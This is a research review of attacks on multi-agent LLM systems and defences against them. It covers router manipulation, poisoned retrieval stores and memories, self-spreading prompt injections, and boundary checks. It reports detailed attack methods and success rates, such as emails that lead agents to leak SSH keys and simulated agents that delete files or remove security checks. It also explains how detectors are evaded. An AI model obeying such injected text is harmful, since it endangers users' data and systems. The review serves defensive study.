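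| Test | Similarity | Matrix factorisation | BERT | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, attacker doesn't know the router | 30% | 37% | not tested | 69% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, same type of attack, maths | 79% | 63% | 90% | 41% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, attacker sees the router's scores, maths | 90% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Shafran and colleagues, attacker tunes the text on another router | 91% | 64% | 65% | 71% |
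| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, towards the cheap model, attacker sees scores, maths | 71% | 95% | 74% | 10% |

The first four rows measure redirection to the expensive model. For each router, the row for Shafran and colleagues gives the average of nine results, from three substitute routers and three sets of questions. That attack used a separate text for each request. The similarity router was the hardest to mislead in the first row and the easiest in the fourth. In the first two rows, the same type of attack produced opposite rankings of the similarity and Llama routers.

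The position of the threshold may explain part of the disagreement. In the third row, the added text raised the similarity router's estimates by only 1.6 percentage points on average but redirected 90% of the requests. The estimates must lie close together, and the researchers had set the threshold at the median estimate, so a small increase pushed many estimates over the threshold. With a threshold further from most estimates, the same router would look much safer. The studies also count success differently. Lin and colleagues include any easy question that ends up at the expensive model, even if it would have gone there without the attack.

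The similarity router was clearly better at resisting poisoned training data. Lin and colleagues added a trigger phrase to 10% of the easy questions in the data and relabelled them as better suited to the expensive model. An attacker might do this by voting on a public website where people compare models' answers. New questions containing the phrase then went to the expensive model 97.9% of the time with the Llama router, 85.9% with matrix factorisation and at most 1.3% with the similarity router. A trained router can learn to associate a phrase with a model, whereas a few shared words probably have little effect on the similarity between two questions. This is a single study, though, and poisoning a tenth of the easy questions on a busy website would take many votes.

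### Detecting altered requests

Perplexity filters have the same weakness here as with agent cards. In a test by Shafran and colleagues, a filter caught 97% of altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones, but at the same threshold it caught none of the requests from an adaptive attack. Combining routers didn't help either. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues let all four routers vote on each request, the attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

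Their own detector, RerouteGuard, compares requests with one another. They trained a small network to distinguish mixed pairs, in which one request is normal and the other altered, from pairs in which both are normal or both are altered. When a new request arrives, the detector pairs it with four requests known to be normal. If the network classifies at least three of the pairs as mixed, the detector blocks the request before it reaches the router. The check takes about nine milliseconds.

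The RerouteGuard detector was 99–100% accurate against three existing attacks. The test texts were new, but the same three methods had produced the training examples, so accuracy against a new method may be lower. On legitimate but difficult requests it was 96% accurate, so it would wrongly block about one in 25 of the requests that most need the expensive model. An adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the router and the detector still succeeded 26–32% of the time, while one who could see only their scores never succeeded.

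### From choosing models to choosing agents

Agent routers that use embeddings have the same basic weakness, because they too compute scores from the text of the request. Someone other than the user can also carry out the attack, since a router may embed subtasks that other agents propose or requests that quote outside documents.

The success rates are much less transferable. The model routers in these tests choose between two options, and text that makes requests look harder pushes them all toward the same option. An agent router ranks many agents, so the added text has to bring the request closer to one particular agent than to any other. How difficult this is depends on where the agents' vectors lie. In the invoice example, turning the request's vector by just over 10 degrees would make the accountant the closest match, but making the weather agent the closest would take about 35 degrees.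 An attacker may therefore find it easier to send a task to a similar agent than to an unrelated one. A final selector, if there is one, might also reject an unsuitable agent, provided that a suitable one is still in the top-k.

None of the experiments on caches and model routers measured how often altered requests reach the wrong agent. However, "Checking agents instead of trusting their descriptions" covers a request-side test of the methods EmbedLLM and ANTAP. Lotfi and colleagues note that researchers have barely explored how attacks on model routers affect the tool calls and delegation that follow. For example, if a router switches an agent to a weaker model, that agent may pass the next subtask to the wrong agent, even if nobody has tampered with the subtask.

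## Poisoned documents in shared stores and memories

An attacker with document access can add a text to a shared store, such as a company wiki, without having to win a task or send a request. The text then reaches any agent whose query matches it, including agents the attacker has never heard of.

Suppose the accounting agent from the invoice example searches the wiki for a supplier's bank details, and an attacker has added a page with a false account number. The search retrieves the page if the page ranks among the top k results. The agent believes the page if it accepts the false number as true. If the page also contains an instruction to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address, the agent obeys the page by sending one. Researchers have to measure these three outcomes separately because agents often ignore text they receive, and a false claim can do harm without any instruction.

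### Getting a text retrieved

In 2024, Zou and colleagues published PoisonedRAG, an early attack of this kind. It targeted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents found by a search. A few malicious texts in the store could make the model give the attacker's chosen answer.

Chang, Bao and colleagues point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026) that many tests of prompt injection skip the search and put the malicious text straight into the model's input. In their own tests, a malicious instruction by itself never reached the top five results. Their attack therefore uses one part of the text to get it retrieved and another to get the model to obey it, as ToolHijacker does. The attacker can add one text to the store and get embeddings from the store's embedding model, but can't see the other documents.

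The researchers tested this attack on 11 standard search benchmarks with 26,000 to 8.8 million documents each. For each of 100 questions per benchmark, they added one malicious text and checked whether it ranked in the top five results. On seven benchmarks, it did for nearly every question. On harder ones such as MS MARCO, the rate was typically above 80% when the matching part of the text was longer. Preparing a text for one question cost as little as $0.21 in embedding fees, and $0.76 with the most expensive service.

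Those tests used one embedding model. Chang and colleagues also tried eight models on a single benchmark of financial questions. The malicious text reached the top five for every question with seven of them and for 90% with OpenAI's. (All the rates in this test are multiples of 10%, so it may have used only ten questions per model.)

The size of the store made no visible difference to the attack's success, but the quality of the honest documents did. Chang and colleagues measured the similarity between the question and the fifth-best honest document, which a malicious text has to beat. This similarity averaged about 0.64 on a medical benchmark where the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and reached 0.82 when it failed. A store is therefore harder to poison on a subject if it has several good documents about it.

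The near-100% figure is for an attacker who knows the question. Rewording the question lowered retrieval of the poisoned text by less than ten percentage points on most benchmarks, and didn't lower it at all when the attacker had planned for rewording. Not knowing the embedding model was a bigger obstacle: when the attacker prepared the text on a different model, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the pair of models. The tests covered only embedding search, without keyword matching or a second model to rerank the results.

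### What agents do with the text

To see what happens after retrieval, Chang and colleagues used real emails from the Enron corpus. They wrote ten questions a mailbox owner might ask, such as how a certain procedure works, and added one malicious email for each. They tested a single agent with several tools and a multi-agent system in which an orchestrator delegates work to agents that search emails, handle files or run code. The table gives the results for the strongest version of the attack, averaged over five repetitions.

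| What the email tried to cause | Retrieved | GPT-4o complied | GPT-4o mini complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent gives a fixed answer | 100% | 16% | 4% |
| One agent sends a phishing link | 100% | 84% | 74% |
| One agent emails all contacts | 98–100% | 98% | 84% |
| One agent runs code that leaks keys | 100% | 2% | 22% |
| Several agents, same goal | 100% | 80% | 36% |

The search found the email almost every time, but compliance ranged from 2% to 98%. A retrieval rate alone therefore gives little idea of the harm. In the last row, one email led GPT-4o to leak the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, in 80% of trials. (The paper's abstract rounds this up to "over 80%".)

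Chang and colleagues suggest that the multi-agent system was more vulnerable because the agent that ran the code saw only a request from a teammate, not the email behind it. That is plausible, but they also adapted the malicious instructions to the multi-agent system, so the rise from 2% to 80% isn't purely an effect of adding agents. The increase was much smaller for GPT-4o mini. The test covered only two models from 2024 and ten questions from one mailbox.

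### False passages without instructions

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents believe false information in retrieved passages. The agents judged 150 factual claims using ten retrieved passages, of which one, three or five contained falsehoods and none contained instructions. The researchers put the false passages directly into the search results, so the test did not measure whether a search would have retrieved them.

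An agent could also abstain, and they left abstentions out of their main measure:

drift rate = wrong verdicts / (right verdicts + wrong verdicts)

The drift rate counts only the claims on which an agent gives a verdict, so it doesn't penalise an agent for admitting that it can't tell. If an agent abstained on 40 of 100 claims and got 30 right and 30 wrong, its drift rate would be 50%, although it gave a wrong verdict on only 30% of the claims.

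Without false passages, the five agents were wrong 7.9% of the time. The drift rate was 40.2% with one false passage in ten, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. Even one false passage in ten was thus enough to mislead the agents often. The levelling off after three is harder to interpret, because the drift rate would not reflect any increase in abstentions when the evidence conflicts.

Passages written in the neutral tone of a news agency misled the agents most, with a drift rate of 54.8%. The rate was 42.4% for formal passages full of citations and 36.9% for rumours. A filter for pushy language would therefore miss the most persuasive false passages.

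Five newer models did better than the older ones, with an average drift rate of 42.5% compared with 58.4% when half the passages were false. Of the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate at 26.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest at 52.4%.

Planted documents can also waste an agent's time. In a second test, Zhan and colleagues added fake papers to a network of real citations, so that an agent following references could get caught in a loop. On average, the newer models entered these loops in 73% of runs and spent more than a third of their steps on fake papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted false claims, still entered loops in 58% of runs.

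### Memories that outlast the task

Many agents save notes at the end of a session and search them at the start of the next. These notes let an agent remember a user's preferences, but they can also preserve malicious text long after the email or web page it came from is gone. Early attacks required the attacker to write to the memory directly or use the agent as its owner does. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls such access impractical and instead studies corrupted tool outputs that an agent saves during normal work.

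In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed such a text through five memory systems. They joined tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark into 155 sequences and added a malicious instruction to one tool output, usually in the first task. They then recorded whether the system stored the instruction, whether it retrieved the instruction in later tasks, and whether the agent acted on it. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 sequences that stayed within one area of work, such as banking. The last column covers instructions that the researchers tuned to each memory system.

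| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on in later tasks | Acted on, tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Most of the differences arose after storage. A-MEM searches whole session notes, so its results usually included the malicious text. Graphiti also stores full records, but its search returns short facts about relationships, which often omitted the instruction. With most systems, when the untuned instruction was retrieved, the agent acted on it in about a quarter of tasks. For A-MEM and Letta, tuning the instruction mainly raised this share, while for Mem0 it also made storage more likely.

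These rates are for memories that started empty, which favours the attacker. In another test, Yang and colleagues first filled each memory with about 50 ordinary conversations and then mixed tasks from all four areas. The agents acted on the malicious instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with Letta they never did. The instruction now competed with many legitimate notes, just as Chang and colleagues' texts competed with relevant documents. But low rates per task can add up. With Memora, the agent acted on the instruction at least once in 45% of the task sequences.

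Removing the original malicious note may not clear the memory of its content, because an agent that acts on the note may record what it did, creating another note with the same content. With A-MEM, such copies appeared in 40% of the retrievals that contained malicious text, and in 63% when the researchers had tuned the instruction. A cleanup therefore needs a record of which entries came from which.

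Poisoning also seems to succeed more often against agents that use their memory more readily. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran 3,240 test cases on two agent programs that used the same language model. OpenClaw saved the malicious content in 34% of cases, and the saved content influenced a later session in 17% of those. For Hermes, the figures were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. The programs probably differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of these choices.

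### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act before an agent stores a text, after a search returns it, or just before it affects a decision. Filters can work at any of these points, but they all have difficulty detecting a false bank account number because it looks like a correct one.

Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection detectors on their malicious texts and found that they caught between 23% and 68%. The best detector, PromptArmor, wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless texts, but another flagged 53%. PromptArmor caught 84% of malicious texts with conspicuous signs of manipulation, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts, past experiences or procedures. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory poisoning helped modestly at best, and PromptArmor's overall detection rate fell slightly.

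It is also hard to set the threshold for a filter that screens memories. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested such filters on agents that work with health records. The filters scored how trustworthy each memory looked and, depending on the threshold, could reject every entry or let subtle attacks through.

Chang and colleagues found that rewording questions, masking random words and filtering by perplexity gave little protection against an attacker who expected these defences (the weakness of perplexity filters with fluent text is described under "Instructions hidden in agent and tool descriptions"). In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), an attack designed around the whole path from storage to action still succeeded 41–66% of the time across the defences tested.

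### Recording who wrote what

Provenance is a record of where a text came from. A system can use it to assess a text by its source as well as its wording, which the attacker controls. Write permissions use the same information earlier, to limit who can add texts to the store. In the invoice example, the company could let only its finance staff edit supplier bank details, which would keep the attacker's page out of the store however well it matched the question.

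Some stores can't be that strict because they depend on contributions from strangers. *PerMIT* (2026) proposes that the community confirm shared entries, and that agents treat an entry as confirmed only when its number of confirmations is above a threshold. Like a limit on entries per publisher, this slows down an attacker only if they have a single account. With many accounts, they could confirm their own entries.

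Provenance also has to outweigh the impression that a text makes. According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a system that infers trust from the content alone gives high trust to a false statement that merely sounds confident. The paper instead takes the lower of two scores:

trust = min(provenance, content)

Suppose an email from an unknown sender has a provenance score of 0.2, but its convincing content scores 0.9. Taking the minimum gives the email a score of 0.2, while averaging would give it 0.55. The low score also carries over to anything derived from the email, such as a summary by a trusted agent. Otherwise an attacker could gain trust just by having an agent rewrite the text.

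Using provenance only as a factor in ranking may give little protection. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) cites one study in which a ranking weighted by provenance did no better than no defence, and another in which memory systems did not block withdrawn entries at retrieval. The first result could arise if high similarity makes up for low trust. Suppose a store ranks entries by 0.8 × similarity + 0.2 × trust. A planted page with similarity 0.95 and trust 0.2 scores 0.80, and a legitimate page with similarity 0.70 and trust 1.0 scores 0.76, so the planted page ranks higher. A rule that excludes everything with trust below 0.5 would remove the planted page regardless of its similarity.

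### Separate stores for different levels of trust

A stricter approach is to keep trusted and untrusted texts in separate stores. Outside texts then can't displace the company's own documents from the top-k results. An agent can search both stores when it gathers background information but use only the trusted one when it makes a payment.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites evidence that poison spreads more readily among agents that share a memory than among agents with separate ones. *AgentKernel* (2026), an operating system design for agents, keeps every memory private unless someone explicitly authorises sharing, and never shares highly sensitive memories automatically.

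Separating private from shared memory moves the risk to the moment when a private entry becomes shared. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a second agent may then get access to material that the first collected for a different task. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks an entry four times: when an agent writes it, when a search retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses it. It gives each entry a risk score from 0 to 1, with 44% of the weight on where the entry came from and how it has been passed on. A score of 0.48 blocks retrieval, but 0.34 is enough to block sharing, so an entry with a score of 0.40 could remain available to the agent that wrote it without entering shared memory, provided it passed the other checks.

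In a test based on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, all four checks had a defence success rate of 88.4%, compared with 65.0% for a version that only filtered retrieved entries. The share of cases in which retrieved poisoned entries did damage fell from 21.6% to 0.1%. Both versions used the same risk scorer, so the gain came from checking at more points.

These figures may overstate how well the defence works. After each task, the guard received feedback from the benchmark on whether the answer was right, and adjusted its trust in the entries involved. Systems in real use seldom get such reliable feedback. The scorer also relies partly on fixed lists of suspicious phrases, and the attackers in most of the tests didn't know about the guard.

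### Combining answers from isolated passages

If a store has to stay open, an agent can limit how much any one document affects the answer. RobustRAG, a 2024 defence, gives each retrieved document to the language model separately and then combines the answers. *RAGSentinel* (2026) explains that this method has a mathematical guarantee, which holds even if the attacker knows the defence, as long as the number of malicious documents stays within a limit.

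A simple majority vote shows why there is a limit. Suppose that c of the retrieved documents lead to the right answer and w lead to the most common wrong one. An attacker who gets m documents into the results may push out m of the right ones and add m votes for the wrong answer. The right answer still wins if

c − m > w + m, which means m < (c − w) / 2

With seven right documents and one wrong one, the vote withstands two malicious documents. But if only one document in the store gives the supplier's account number, c = 1 and w = 0, and one malicious document can overturn the result. Isolation therefore works best for widely documented facts and worst for the specific records that companies often keep in only one place.

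*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) compares documents instead of answers. A language model marks each pair of documents that contradict each other, and the system keeps the largest set without contradictions. It also gives more weight to documents with a higher search rank or a better reliability score. An attacker can tune text to rank highly, so a reliability score based on provenance may be safer than search rank.

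Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, go further and never let the model that writes the answer read the documents. One agent reads them and reduces each to short factual claims. A second agent, which sees only the claims, calculates a risk for each:

risk = influence × (1 − support)

Influence is how much the answer would change without the claim, and support is the share of other documents' claims about the same thing that agree with it. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and a support of 0.1 has a risk of 0.81 and fails because it is over the limit of 0.65. A third agent decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, and a fourth writes the answer from them.

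They tested this on five collections with about 50 questions each. Without a defence, the model endorsed the attacker's false claim on 27.5% of the questions. The rate was 26.0% with TrustRAG, which scores documents by how well they agree, 14.3% with RobustRAG and 2.1% with Cordon-MAS. In a smaller test, telling the model to look for contradictions lowered the rate from 34% to 24%. The model sometimes noted a contradiction while reasoning but still endorsed the false claim.

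The 2.1% is uncertain, because on one collection the rate was 2% for one sample of questions and 26.5% for another. With no attack, Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of the questions and refused the rest. The answers it gave were right more often than those of an undefended system, but because of the refusals it answered only about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% without the defence. It also took 2.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much.

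Adaptive attacks in which several malicious documents supported one another got through the whole system 63.3% of the time. The risk formula treats agreement between documents as independent evidence, but the agreement isn't independent if one attacker wrote them all. Yu and colleagues conclude that a system facing such an attacker needs evidence from outside the store, such as provenance or a verified knowledge base.

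## Injected instructions passed from agent to agent

A poisoned document can harm agents that never retrieve it. Suppose the translator in the invoice example copies a hidden instruction from an invoice into its translation. The accounting agent then receives the instruction from another agent on its team, which it may trust more than an outside document. A filter that checks only outside documents would not examine the translation.

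An injected instruction spreads from agent to agent only if an agent receives it, acts on it, and includes it in an output that reaches another agent. Agents sometimes do only part of this. An agent might carry out the instruction without passing it on, or quote it in a summary without obeying it.

### A simplified model of spread

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the average number of new cases that each case causes. The same number, R, gives a rough picture of how an injection spreads. Call an agent affected if it acts on the instruction and also passes it on. Then

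R = n × a × c

where n is the average number of new agents that an affected agent's output reaches, a is the chance that an agent acts on the instruction when it arrives, and c is the chance that an agent that acts on it also includes it in its own output.

Suppose a and c are both 0.5, so that one recipient in four becomes affected, and the outbreak starts with one agent.

| New agents reached by each affected agent | R | New affected agents in round 5 |
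|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 7.6 |

When R is below 1, each round affects fewer agents than the last, and the spread dies out. At R = 0.75, it affects four agents on average, including the first. When R is above 1, the rounds grow until the network runs short of unaffected agents. The three rows differ only in routing. If each affected agent sends one output to one other agent, R can't exceed 1, however persuasive the text is. A group message or a shared memory can raise n well above 1. An embedding router can too, if the text's vector is close to the vectors of many agents' requests.

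This simplified model treats all agents alike, although a network in which half the agents ignored the instruction would have half the R. It also leaves out random variation. With n = 6, the first agent would still have an 18% chance (0.75⁶) of affecting no other agent.

### Where the spread stops

In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) measured the steps separately. One agent read a web page containing an instruction to send a report to an unauthorised address, then wrote a summary of the page to a shared memory. A second agent read the summary and sent a report. The instruction contained a unique code that Wang could search for in the logs to see how far the instruction had travelled.

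With GPT-4o mini and with DeepSeek Chat, the code got into the summary and the second agent carried out the instruction in all eight runs. With GPT-5 mini, this happened in three of 20 runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the code never got into the summary in 40 runs. The second agent obeyed every instruction that reached it, so the result depended only on the agent that wrote the summary. A network might gain most by using a resistant model wherever outside text enters a shared memory. But Wang found signs, from only three runs per combination, that a Claude model gives less protection when it reads the memory than when it writes to it.

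The chance that a model acts on an instruction also depends on how the instruction arrives. DeepSeek Chat ignored the instruction in all 24 runs where Wang had placed it in memory beforehand, and obeyed it in all eight where a tool returned it. Testing only one of these channels would have made the model look either perfectly safe or completely unsafe. Three defences, tested separately and together, stopped none of the web-page and tool attacks on GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek Chat, because each monitored a channel other than the one that carried the instruction.

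### Text that agents copy and pass on

A 2024 paper presented Morris II, a self-copying injection described in the paper's abstract as the first worm aimed at networks of generative AI applications. Schneier quotes the abstract in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. In July 2026, Willison described in *AI Worming through Word* how Copilot for Word, a commercial product, could copy hidden instructions from a source document into the one it was writing.

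The most detailed test so far is *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL. The researchers studied ideas and goals that an agent adopts and then persuades other agents to adopt. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. The researchers put the idea in one agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) and allowed that agent only to send direct messages. They counted another agent as affected if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the idea.

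Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread among agents running nearly every model. A text promoting AI domination over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Texts spread much less often when the starting agent could contact only one teammate, who could contact the rest. In the simplified model, this cuts n for the first agent from five to one, and the teammate must then pass the text on for it to spread further.

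The other experiment imitated a large, loose network in which agents meet briefly in pairs. After each meeting, the agents lost their conversation and kept only their files, including an identity file that the software loaded into the system prompt at the start of every session. Papadopoulos and colleagues used four texts containing instructions that ranged from creating a file with a cryptocurrency advert to deleting a user's files. The table shows what happened when an affected agent met a new one.

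| Where the affected agent kept the text | Share of agents | New agent affected | Text not passed on | New agent didn't adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that kept the injected text in an ordinary file usually did not mention it at the next meeting. An agent that can rewrite its own system prompt is therefore much more likely to pass the text on, and write-protecting the system prompt file should slow the spread considerably.

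Weighting the two rows by their shares gives a 50% chance that each meeting affects a new agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that if this chance is p, spread tends to grow when each affected agent meets more than 1/p others. Here, the threshold would be two meetings per affected agent.

That is probably close to a worst case, because the researchers had selected the most successful texts from many candidates and the agents had nothing else to do. Agents with coding tasks spread the texts less, mostly because they focused on their project files and failed to pass the texts on. Agents were also more suspicious when told they were on a social network. When the researchers built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the same method of selecting texts produced none that spread well. They also examined posts from the real Moltbook and found several attempts but no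 clear success.

The text also changed as agents retold it. In some runs, the share of affected agents stayed steady over ten meetings, but the original idea faded until little remained except a habit of passing something on. Counting affected agents can therefore overstate how far the attacker's goal has spread.

### A one-paragraph warning

The most effective defence in these experiments also took the least effort. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the agents' system prompts warning them about self-spreading patterns of thought, and infection rates fell to nearly zero. According to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026), the researchers then spent 15 rounds tuning texts to overcome the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of more than 150 candidates got past a single handover. In many cases, the warned agent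 persuaded the affected one to remove the text from its identity file.

The warning probably works so well because self-spreading text has to contain instructions to copy it into the agent's own instructions and recruit other agents. Few legitimate messages contain such instructions, so a warned agent has a clear sign to look for. An injection meant only to cause one wrong payment lacks that sign. The tuned attack was limited to one model and one fairly simple search method, so it is unclear how well the warning would work against a stronger attacker.

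Some models resisted without being warned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to follow the text even when the researchers had placed it in the model's own identity file, and alerted its partner instead. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in this experiment, so general capability is a poor guide to resistance. In a case study from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent refused more than 14 variations of a request to broadcast injected instructions to other agents, although this is evidence from only one agent.

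### OpenAI's simulated cases

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". The discovery came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI had introduced in *GPT‑Red* (2026) and that attacks other models to find their weaknesses. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in June GPT-Red found text that made an agent both carry out the attacker's task and reproduce the text in an output that others could read.

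In the simplest case, an agent answering an email followed a hidden instruction to change the language of its reply and quote the entire email, so the reply carried the instruction to the recipient. In other cases, agents deleted a folder of reports or removed a security check from software before copying the instruction into a file. The vulnerable models in the email and file cases were research versions based on GPT-5.4 mini. A longer attack through Slack worked on GPT-5.5.

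All of this took place in simulations and had no effect outside them. As Cross points out, OpenAI's examples also show one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of agents infecting each other. Nobody can calculate R from these examples, because it remains unknown how many more agents the text would reach and how many of those would obey it.

OpenAI responded by making self-replication one of GPT-Red's goals when it attacks models in training. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) quotes the company as expecting future models to be more robust because they will already have been exposed to such injections.

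### Reaching one powerful agent

An injection may do harm without multiplying if it passes from an agent that reads web pages to one that can delete files. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, tested attacks of this kind on three frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The attacker could place content where an outward-facing agent would find it, send requests through the public interface and read the final answers, but had no access to the agents' messages, memories or settings. The weakness was that agents treated the previous agent's output as a legitimate part of the task.

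The attacks caused a harmful action in 40–78% of attempts, depending on the framework and which of five layouts connected the agents. On two real applications, one for research reports and one for stock trading, they succeeded in 85% of attempts across 20 scenarios.

Two older attacks not designed for teams of agents never caused such an action on the same frameworks, although they succeeded 37–77% of the time against single agents. Splitting work among agents therefore stops some injections by accident, much as an embedding search drops crude injections before they reach the final selector. An attacker who plans for either effect can get around it.

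An injected instruction reaches the end of a path only if every handover works, so longer paths help the defender. If an instruction has to pass through three independent handovers and each works 90% of the time, it arrives in 73% of attempts. If all the paths in this test had three independent handovers, success rates of 40% and 78% would mean that each handover worked about 74% and 92% of the time, respectively. Real handovers are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation suggests that even the less vulnerable systems passed on most of the injected instructions they received.

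Keeping the network's layout secret gave little protection, because the agents' answers revealed enough for the attacker to work it out. Liang, Yin and colleagues also built a prototype defence, T-Guard, which adjusts how much agents trust each other based on their place in the network and is designed to contain an attack as it spreads. It blocked 94.8% of the attacks in preliminary experiments.

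### Two harmless-looking parts

Routing can also bring together two pieces of text that do nothing on their own. In Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, one piece is a phrase in the user's request and the other is hidden text in the prompt of one compromised agent. The system splits the request into parts and routes each part to an agent. The attack works only if the part with the phrase reaches the compromised agent:

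P(success) = P(the phrase reaches that agent) × P(the hidden text then works)

Arif and colleagues tried three layouts. In a star, a central agent sends each part directly to another agent. In a chain, the parts pass through the agents in sequence. In a directed acyclic graph, paths can branch and merge but not loop. They ran 50 episodes per configuration and counted a success when the compromised agent's output contained a marker string. The table gives success rates with both pieces present. The rates are for an untuned attack, except in the last column, which gives a tuned attack's rate averaged over the layouts.

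| Model | Star | Chain | Graph | Average | Average after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 20% | 10% | 40% | 23% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 40% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 40% | 40% | 33% | 65% |

No layout was consistently the safest. The graph layout was the most vulnerable with Gemma and the least vulnerable with Mistral. With only 50 episodes and three small models, some of these differences may be noise.

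The rise after tuning is harder to interpret because one of the tuned quantities was the router's probability of sending the phrase to the compromised agent. Arif and colleagues say that the attacker can't modify the router, yet the attacker chooses this probability. If the router instead picked evenly among 20 agents in a star, the phrase would reach the compromised one 5% of the time, so the attack could succeed at most that often. A real attacker would have to raise that probability some other way, such as with a crafted request or a false agent card, and the experiment doesn't measure how hard that is.

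Arif and colleagues describe accidental activations as near zero, but in their own results the tuned hidden text worked without the phrase in up to half of the episodes. A registry that tested the compromised agent on ordinary requests might have noticed a problem. Filters that checked one message at a time did badly. Llama Guard and PromptGuard, two families of models for detecting harmful text, caught many of the untuned attacks but far fewer of the tuned ones. Arif and colleagues conclude that a defence has to consider which texts reach an agent together and where each came from.

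### No test of embedding-based delivery

None of these experiments used embeddings to deliver the injected text. Papadopoulos and colleagues used direct messages and, in one variation, social media posts. Wang's agents looked up a named entry in a shared memory. OpenAI's simulations used email, files and Slack. Liang and Yin's attacks followed the systems' normal workflows, and Arif and colleagues replaced the router with a probability formula. The results show that agents often pass injected instructions on, but not how far those instructions would spread through an embedding router.

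Embedding search can either hinder or help the spread of an injection. The sender of a direct message decides who receives it, but text found through embedding search has to score well against another agent's request, and has to do so again after every retelling. Summarising an injection changes its vector, which might drop it out of the top-k. But a copy that stays close to common requests could reach agents that the affected agent has never contacted.

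Some indirect evidence comes from earlier attacks, mentioned by Papadopoulos and colleagues, that spread through a shared memory with retrieval. The memory stores incoming text word for word, and no agent has to be persuaded to copy it. Such retrieval systems usually search by embedding. In the memory tests by Yang and colleagues, described under "Poisoned documents in shared stores and memories", agents also wrote malicious content back into a searchable memory, but the agent that later read the content was the same one that had written it.

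### Checks at the boundaries between agents

Paul and Nandy (2026) tested defences that sit between agents in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. Their system analysed financial documents with six agents: an orchestrator, four specialists (retrieval, code, analysis and compliance) and an agent that wrote the output. They listed 14 routes for an injection, tried 50 texts on each, and counted an attack as successful when an agent did something outside its permitted role. They ran every route on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three success rates.

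The routes fall into four groups: user input, tool outputs, messages between agents, and attacks on the orchestrator's coordination, such as sending work to the wrong specialist. The table shows success rates for each group.

| Defence | User input (3 routes) | Tool outputs (4) | Agent messages (4) | Orchestrator (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
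| Sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Scoped privileges | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that overall success fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. The rates in the last row average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes, so one of the figures may be wrong, but the reduction is large either way.

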